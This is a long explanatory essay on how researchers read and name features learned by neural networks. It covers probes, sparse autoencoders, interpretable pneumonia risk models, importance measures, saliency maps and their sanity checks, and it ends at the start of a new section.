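# Reading and naming the features a deep network has learned

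## What a network learns, and what it takes to read and name it

In machine learning, a feature is a property of the input that a model uses to make its prediction. For a long time, people chose the features. An engineer who wanted to sort photographs first computed properties such as colours and edges from the raw pixels and gave those numbers to the model, as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes. A hand-engineered feature has a name before training starts, because somebody had to decide to compute it. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, takes the raw pixels or text and learns its own intermediate features during training, so they start out unnamed.

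Interpretability research tries to find such features and describe them in words. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits, points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Someone who did understand them could monitor and control a system better, and might also learn some science from it, for instance from a network that predicts protein structures. The review also acknowledges that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of "feature". The working definition here is a property of the input that a network represents in its internal numbers.

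### One layer, worked by hand

Take a toy network with two input columns, "age" in decades and "pulse" in tens of beats per minute. A person of 60 with a pulse of 80 enters as the pair (6, 8). The first layer has two neurons. Each one multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. That last step is the nonlinearity, and this common version of it goes by the name ReLU. For a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂:

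activation = max(0, w₁ × age + w₂ × pulse)

Most real networks also add a constant for each neuron, which this toy network leaves out. Neuron 1 has the weights 1 and −0.5, and neuron 2 has the weights −1 and 1. For the 60-year-old, neuron 1 gives 6 − 4 = 2 and neuron 2 gives −6 + 8 = 2. These outputs are the neurons' activations, and together they form the layer's activation vector, (2, 2). A second layer would take that vector as its input and do the same kind of arithmetic with its own weights.

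The "age" column means age because a person typed ages into it. Duede (2023) observes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that nearly every variable in a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, has a meaning of this sort. But nobody chose what neuron 1 would compute. Training set its weights to whatever reduced the prediction error, and the result was "age minus half the pulse, where that is positive". That formula can still serve as a rough name when there are two inputs and one layer, but the equivalent formula for a network with thousands of inputs and dozens of layers would not help a reader.

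Neither neuron's activation equals age, but the two together determine it. Doubling the first activation and adding the second cancels out the pulse and leaves the age: 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. A fixed weighting of a layer's neurons, here (2, 1), is a direction, and how far an activation vector extends along it can represent a feature. Researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But there are infinitely many directions, and most have no obvious meaning. *Learned Features* reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the 256 channels of one image-network layer with 256 mixtures of those channels. They chose the mixtures so that the network performed as well as before, but fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a human concept.

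Researchers have not settled how much of what a network has learned is represented as directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that some concepts are represented this way, from a strong one, that all are. Several lines of work support the weak hypothesis, but counterexamples in some models count against the strong one.

A learned representation is the pattern of activations that a trained layer produces for an input. Duede warns that the word "representation" makes it easy to confuse two senses. A pattern can represent in the functional sense, by affecting what the network does next, even if none of its parts corresponds to a part of the world. He argues that researchers often assume the parts do correspond, and then look for what they represent. If every unit takes part in everything, the individual units may have no nameable contents to find. The objection is fair,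 but it applies more strongly to neurons than to directions. The toy layer still represents age even though no single neuron corresponds to it.

### Readout, label and explanation

"Reading" a feature can mean three different jobs, and success at one of them often passes for success at all three.

A readout is a procedure that recovers a feature's value from the activations. The weighting (2, 1) is a readout of age. Nobody can derive a readout by algebra in a real network, so a researcher who already has a concept in mind collects examples with known answers and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this method with reverse engineering, which splits the network into components, describes each one, and then checks the descriptions. Reverse engineering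 can find features nobody expected, including some that we have no word for.

A label is the words that a person or a model attaches to a neuron or direction. The usual method is to collect the inputs that activate the neuron most and look for what they have in common. But it is too easy to find a plausible label this way. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found convincing descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also cite a study of BERT, a language model, in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

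An explanation describes how the network uses the feature. Suppose the toy network's output is the sum of the two activations. Here is the arithmetic for three people who each have a pulse of 80.

| Age | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of age (2 × first + second) | Output (first + second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

From the first person to the second, the readout follows age exactly, but the output stays the same. The layer contains age and the label "age" is right, but the network does not use it for these two people, because the sum of the two activations is half the pulse. A probe would have scored perfectly here. This is why Sharkey and colleagues treat probes as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, which must then be tested by an experiment on the network itself.

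The account fails in another way for the 30-year-old. Neuron 1 has hit zero, so the readout gives 50 instead of 30, and the output now depends on age. Both the readout and the explanation were correct for one range of inputs and wrong outside it. A researcher who had tested only people over 50 would have missed both errors.

### Five tests of a reading

At a minimum, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it tracks the computation the model actually performs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls faithfulness non-negotiable and cautions that a feature whose top examples look beautiful may still be irrelevant to the behaviour under study. No single measurement settles whether an explanation is faithful. Five tests cover most of what researchers measure instead: description, cause, coverage, stability and added value.

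**Description.** A label should predict when the feature is active and when it is not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, call this standard "all and only": a neuron labelled "years between 2000 and 2003" should respond to every such year and to nothing else. They measure failures with two scores. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the label. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, was labelled "days of the week". It was active for a sentence with "Wednesday", inactive for one with "Thursday", and active for one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Looking only at the inputs that activate the neuron most would not have revealed the Thursday error.

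We can test a label causally by changing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Huang and colleagues give the model the prompt "The year after Y is", which it reliably completes with Y + 1. They then replace one neuron's activation with the value it takes for a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer with the year after that different one.

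Two other interventions are common. Ablation removes a component or feature, typically by setting it to zero, to see how the output changes. In the toy network, ablating neuron 1 for the 60-year-old cuts the output from 4 to 2. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the output a certain way.

Interventions need as much care as probes do, because the direction from which one can read a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the activations. An extra decade of age moves the toy activations by (1, −1), and adding that amount leaves the output at 4, as it should. Steering along the readout weights (2, 1) instead raises the output to 7. An experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the network relies on age, when the output rose because the steering also changed the implied pulse.

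Ablation has a comparable weakness. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Some entries contain unwanted parts that cancel one another in the sum, and removing one entry breaks the cancellation. In four models, the parts that had been cancelling accounted for 88 to 100% of the average damage from ablating a top-ranked entry. A large effect therefore shows that the reconstruction depended on the entry, but doesn't by itself show that the model uses the property in the entry's label.

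**Coverage.** How much of the activation, or of the network, does the reading account for? For methods that rebuild activations from named parts, the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained. Write x for the true activation vector, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation vector:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The double bars denote the length of a vector. If the average squared distance of activations is 10 from their mean and 1 from their reconstructions, the fraction is 0.9. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

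Explained variance gives most weight to whatever varies most, and in some language models a few unusually large activation values make a single direction dominate. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, that direction holds about 99.9% of the variance at the layer Delisle and Tan studied. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance there but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the total figure alone makes the reconstruction look better than it is.

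Some checks do not depend on variance. One is to run the model on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones and measure how much worse it performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite such an experiment on GPT-4, in which using a dictionary of 16 million entries raised the model's error to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. For an explanation of a particular behaviour, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a completeness test, in which the researcher replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline and checks whether the behaviour persists.

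**Stability.** In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

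Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature came back. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Together, the unstable features still filled much the same region of activation space each time, as if two people had drawn different axes on the same sheet of paper. The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions than the stable ones.

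That last finding is probably compatible with Delisle and Tan's result for GPT-2, even though 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when ablated failed to recur in another run. Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across the whole dictionary. They attribute the exception among the top features to the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can reconstruct in infinitely many ways. When they removed that direction before training, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. All three groups retrained only the autoencoder, so their results don't show whether retraining the language model would produce the same features, which is a harder question.

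A reading **adds value** if it beats a simpler method at the same job. Delisle and Tan, for example, compared their autoencoders with principal component analysis, a much older technique that finds the directions of greatest variance, and allowed each method 64 components per input. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations better, but the comparison covered only reconstruction. For a practical job such as catching harmful requests, the alternative might be a plain probe or a second model that just reads the text. A dictionary feature that does the job worse than either adds no value there, however good its label.

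Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison on real tasks as the highest of these standards, and note that few researchers attempt it. Their January 2025 review concluded that, where researchers had, the tools had "not proven to be consistently useful". The claim to be judged extends that conclusion to all five tests. It holds that no method has yet worked reliably at reading and naming what a deep network has learned. Because the claim is about reliability, a single thoroughly understood neuron or a single bad label cannot settle it. Sharkey and colleagues also criticize "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying tasks chosen because they are easy to define and take apart. To count against the claim, a method would have to work reliably on features and tasks that were not chosen for that reason.

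## A pneumonia risk model whose inputs already have names

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. With such predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression, a much simpler method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why, and then applies a model that people can read to one of the project's datasets.

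Another method in the project exposed the problem by learning rules that a person could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

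The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by deleting the asthma column and retraining. But they worried because they had no way to know which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

### A model made of readable terms

The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. It describes each one with 46 hand-engineered features, such as age, blood test results and findings from a chest X-ray. Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has this form:

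log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying to the probability of surviving. β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that turns one input into a risk score. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The last sum allows for pairs of inputs that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The finished model has 46 single terms and 10 pair terms.

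The model makes a prediction by adding 56 terms to a baseline, and nothing else goes into it. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, the total is about −0.85, or a risk of 30%.

This readability did not reduce accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On 4,352 test patients, the additive model scored 0.858 and logistic regression 0.843. The older neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model came close to matching them.

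The readable model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its asthma graph showed this. A test score could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients and the model was right about them. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the same cause, and the 1990s project had missed both patterns. These two findings were the readable model's clearest contribution, since the asthma rule was already known and logistic regression had shown it too.

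A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) used an interactive editor to set the term to zero in a model trained on the same dataset, consulting a physician on a video call. They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whom the model had given about the same risk as people 30 years younger. That edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The small loss doesn't show that the edits were right, because the data contain little about asthmatics who did not get intensive care. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments are needed to determine how high the asthma score should be.

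Even names that people chose can mislead. The "heart rate" column contains a zero for 91% of patients, which means either nobody measured the rate or staff assumed it was normal. It has no values between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. A more accurate name would be "heart rate, if abnormal". Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem only because the graph had an odd shape.

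A model's readability also depends on its size. The same team built a second model, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the paper, they presented the top six terms for each of three patients rather than going through the full model.

### Measuring importance

Which of the 46 inputs matters most? Caruana and colleagues mention several ways to rank terms, including the loss of AUC when a term is removed and the largest score the term can give any patient. They conclude that no one measure is correct or best. A small invented model shows why:

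risk score = 0.03 × age in years + 0.5 × cancer

Cancer is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. The **raw coefficients** are 0.03 for age in years and 0.5 for cancer. The larger coefficient doesn't show that cancer is more important, because the two inputs are in different units. Measuring age in decades would change its coefficient to 0.3 without changing any prediction.

A **standardised coefficient** removes the units by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input. (Many textbooks also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose the standard deviation of age is 15 years and 10% of patients have cancer, which gives the cancer column a standard deviation of 0.3. The standardised coefficients are 0.45 for age and 0.15 for cancer. Age now comes first because patients differ a lot in age and few have cancer.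 For a patient who has cancer, cancer still adds 0.5 to the score, about as much as 17 years of age.

**Permutation importance** works for any model, because it needs only predictions. The researcher shuffles one column so that each patient gets another patient's value, leaves the other columns alone, and measures how much the error grows. For a well-fitted linear model and squared error, the expected increase is 2 × (coefficient × standard deviation)². This is 0.405 for age and 0.045 for cancer, so age is nine times as important as cancer by this measure, instead of three times. When inputs are related, shuffling creates patients who could not exist, and the model's predictions for them may mean little.

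The **Shapley value** divides up a single prediction. It comes from game theory, where it shares a team's winnings among the players. For input i out of n inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction from also learning input i, and the first bracket weights that change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which one could learn the inputs.

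Take a patient whose predicted risk is 10% when nothing is known, 20% when only age is known, 16% when only cancer is known, and 30% when both are. With two inputs, both orders get a weight of one half:

- Age: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 16) = 12 points
- Cancer: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 20) = 8 points

The values add up to 20 points, exactly the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. With 46 inputs, there are about 35 trillion sets of the other inputs to consider for each input, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets or uses a shortcut that suits the model.

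The model can't run with inputs missing, and the formula doesn't specify how to fill them in, so v(S) depends on the method the researcher chooses. The researcher could, for example, draw the missing values from all patients, or only from patients who match on the known inputs. When inputs are related, these two methods can give very different results.

### Inputs that share information

Suppose a hospital takes each patient's temperature with two thermometers, whose readings, x₁ and x₂, almost always agree. If y = 3x₁ predicts the outcome well, then y = 3x₂ and y = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ predict it almost equally well. The table treats the readings as identical, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives Shapley values for a patient whose readings are both 2. Each cell lists x₁ first.

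| Model | Permutation importance | Shapley value, filling in from all patients | Shapley value, filling in from matching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3x₁ | 18 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| y = 3x₂ | 0 and 18 | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| y = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 4.5 and 4.5 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The first two measures describe what each model uses, and they change completely between models that make the same predictions. Splitting the weight also makes temperature look less important overall, since the two permutation scores in the last row add up to 9 instead of 18. The final column is the same for every model only because it measures the information an input carries, so a thermometer gets half the credit even when the model ignores it.

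Statisticians call this situation collinearity. Small accidents in the training data, or the training method's bias toward small weights, determine which of the models training produces. Even y = 5x₁ − 2x₂, which gives the second thermometer a negative weight, does nearly as well. A reading of importance can therefore fail the test of stability even when every input has a name. The pneumonia model has this problem too. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of its graphs would change if they added or removed related features and retrained.

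### Weight, signal and cause

A large weight need not mark an input that carries the signal at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up the brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

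x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so s = x₁ − x₂

The best model gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is just as large because the model uses it to subtract the heartbeat. An input used this way is called a suppressor. In another example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to the channel with no information about the classes as to the other channel.

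Haufe and colleagues propose a way to correct the weights. For a model that extracts a single signal, they compute the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If s and d are independent, the covariance of x₂ with the output is zero, as it should be. They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The raw weights of three classifiers had correlations with the true pattern of between 0.44 and 0.76, while the corrected patterns had correlations of 0.96 or more. Weights need no correction if the inputs are uncorrelated, but Haufe and colleagues say that inputs from brain recordings hardly ever are.

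Whether x₂ counts as important depends on what one wants to know. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a definition of importance that requires a statistical association with the outcome, and x₂ has none. But the model depends on x₂, since shuffling its values would ruin the predictions. Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction. The corrected pattern helps a surgeon who must know where in the brain a function resides, while an engineer building a brain-computer interface mainly needs accurate predictions and can use the original weights.

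Neither the weights nor the corrected pattern shows what causes the outcome in the world. Changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, so the asthma term describes the model correctly, but it would be a terrible description of the disease. The score combines the effect of asthma with the effect of the care that asthmatics received, and the model has no input that separates the two. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining, and predicts that the asthma term would then probably raise the risk, even though the disease itself had not changed.

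### Why a hidden weight is not a coefficient

The neural networks of the 1990s were trained to predict the same outcome from patient records, but nobody could look up the effect of asthma in them. A network's weights do not directly give the importance of each feature, though many people believe they do.

The toy network of age (in decades) and pulse (in tens of beats) shows the problem with this. Its output is the sum of two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, age − 0.5 × pulse) and h₂ = max(0, pulse − age), so each has an outgoing weight of 1. In a regression, a coefficient of 1 on age would mean that an extra decade raises the output by 1, but the weight of 1 on h₁ means that an extra unit of h₁ does, and h₁ has no name. Ranking the hidden neurons by weight would therefore give their importance without identifying the features they represent.

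The weights on the inputs do have names at one end, but their effect has to pass through the rest of the network. For three people with a pulse of 80, an extra year of age has these effects, expressed per decade:

| Age | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 (neuron inactive) | −1 | −1 |
| 60 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 90 | +1 | 0 (neuron inactive) | +1 |

With the same weights, age can lower the output, raise it or have no effect, depending on which neurons are active, so no single number can describe its importance here. The effect of age also varies in the pneumonia model, but a doctor can see all of that variation in one graph, plus any pair terms that include age. In a deep network, the effect of one input travels along a huge number of paths, and whether each path is active can depend on all the other inputs.

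The numbering of the neurons is also arbitrary. If we swap the two neurons and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. So "the weight on neuron 1" can mean something different in each trained network, whereas "the coefficient of age" always refers to age.

The size of a hidden weight is arbitrary too. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, h₁ for the 60-year-old rises from 2 to 20, but its contribution to the output is still 0.1 × 20 = 2. The same works for any positive factor c, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z). We can therefore make the outgoing weight as small as we like without making the neuron less important.

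Standardising fixes this last problem, as it did when measuring age in decades changed the coefficient for age. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weight by the standard deviation of its activation cancels the factor of 10 and gives a reasonable measure of how strongly the neuron affects the next layer. We still can't tell from this measure what the neuron represents or what the later layers do with it.

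Permutation importance and Shapley values need only a network's inputs and outputs, not its hidden weights. They could have scored asthma as a named input to a network trained on patient records. When a network classifies photographs, however, the same approach gives Shapley-style scores to pixels, which are identified only by their position in the image.

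## Heat maps that mark which pixels mattered

A patient record with 46 columns has 46 importance scores, which a person can read as a list. Even a photograph of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so researchers colour each pixel by its score instead. The resulting picture, called a heat map or saliency map, was the first widely used way to extend importance scores from regression to deep networks.

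### From coefficient to gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is to the score for a class such as "dog". A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but for very small changes to the picture it behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel's value changes.

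Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all of these rates in one pass. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and used the largest of a pixel's three colour values as its score. They used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained their network only on the names of the objects. A segmentation program took the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in each map and used them to fill in the rest of the object. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, who had trained on object locations. The maps clearly contained information about where objects were, but the competition did not test whether the network had used those pixels for its answer.

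### Integrated gradients

Because the gradient covers only tiny changes, it can miss an input that obviously mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because changing x slightly leaves the output at 1. Yet x is the only input, so it must have caused the entire rise from 0 to 1.

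Their solution is to compare the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any features, usually an all-black picture. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulate the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is ½. The integrated gradient is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

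The integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Shapley values also have this property, called completeness, but the two methods can still disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed, whichever changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

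The scores also depend on the baseline. A pixel whose value matches the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, the pure black parts of a black cat can never count as important.

SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, also works on deep networks. For images, the software estimates these values by blocking out groups of pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that inputs that mix the picture with the baseline could distort the scores, because such inputs may not resemble anything in the training data.

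### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network learned. If a map hardly changes, it can't have been explaining what the network had learned.

Their largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on pictures of clothing. They randomised the layer nearest the output and recomputed the maps, then repeated this one layer at a time, working down until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a second version, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others intact.

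They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the results for six of the methods. Two of these methods use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

| Method | How it scores the pixels | Effect of randomising the weights |
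|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated from a baseline | Object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
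| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, guided backpropagation produced practically the same map from random weights as from trained ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label "2". These networks could memorise their training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit and could easily have looked plausible.

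An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar pictures without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single convolutional layer. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby neurons are active. In an area of uniform colour the same neurons are active everywhere, while at an edge the pattern changes, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. People also expect an object's outline to matter, so such a map looks right to them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail the test are useless for debugging a model, and that looking at the maps is a poor way to choose between methods.

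### Is the test fair?

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They point out that it had ignored the signs of the scores and had counted the black background, which makes up nearly 80% of a typical digit picture and scores zero whatever the weights are. These shared zeros pushed the rank correlation close to 1. Without them it dropped to about 0.4, and with the signs restored it dropped to 0.

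In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues report the correlations both with and without signs, and they agree that the signed correlation drops to about zero. But they stand by their warning about appearances, because the bird is still visible in the picture. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the way people display the scores needs more work. So integrated gradients does depend on the weights, but a person looking at the map may not be able to tell.

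Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map would highlight the digit, and a map from a random network might well do the same. They therefore built tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas with a random network they highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation passes the test on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones.

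The randomisation test can also give bad methods high scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because its maps never resemble each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may help them pass. The paper also shows that neurons with large activations in the lower layers are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above them are random, so some similarity between the maps is correct. This explains the similarity in the early steps of the randomisation better than in the last step, when no trained layers remain and guided backpropagation still gives the same map.

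Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, which had beaten it in the randomisation test. Blurring is also a flawed test, because it creates unnatural pictures. Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, describes how both the methods and the tests for judging them give conflicting results across the field.

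Binder and colleagues would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check but stop using it to rank methods, which seems right. Researchers still use the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP for deep networks passes it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when the classifier's weights were randomised.

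### What the scores cannot guarantee

Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map. A user usually has a more specific question, such as whether a network's diagnosis would change if the watermark on an X-ray were slightly brighter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients can't be relied on to answer questions like this.

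The toy network of age and pulse shows how scores measured against a baseline fail. A 90-year-old with a pulse of 80 and a baseline 30-year-old with the same pulse both get an output of 5. The scores must add up to the difference in output, which is 0. Pulse scores 0 because it is the same for both people, so age must score 0 too. But an extra year of age would raise the 90-year-old's output, as the gradient correctly shows. The age score misses this because it measures only the net change between the ages of 30 and 90, over which the output falls from 5 to 4 and then climbs back to 5.

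The proof shows this in general. If a model depends on a single input, completeness fixes that input's score at f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. We can choose any behaviour near x and then change the function further away until the score has any value we want. Two networks can therefore give the input the same score even though one network's output rises near x and the other's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs using a second property, linearity. It requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

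Now take any rule for drawing conclusions from the scores, such as "a positive score means that increasing this input raises the output". Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't report one that is absent, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

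which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are.
- The input can vary continuously around x, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about. A black image normally does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to bend in the way the proof needs. Moderately large ReLU networks are.

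This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and two similar methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images. The gradient's failure on images is expected, because the experiment changed inputs by up to 10% of their range and the gradient is only guaranteed to be right for tiny changes.

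The theorem does not rule out reliable answers for linear models, or for tiny changes in any model with a gradient. It also does not rule out changing the input and running the network again. Suppose we want to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the pixel does. By a formula that Bilodeau and colleagues derive, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never give a false alarm. Testing ten pixels at once takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Attribution therefore adds little when the question is precise and involves few inputs, but repeated trials are impractical for a whole photograph.

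### Different maps from equally good networks

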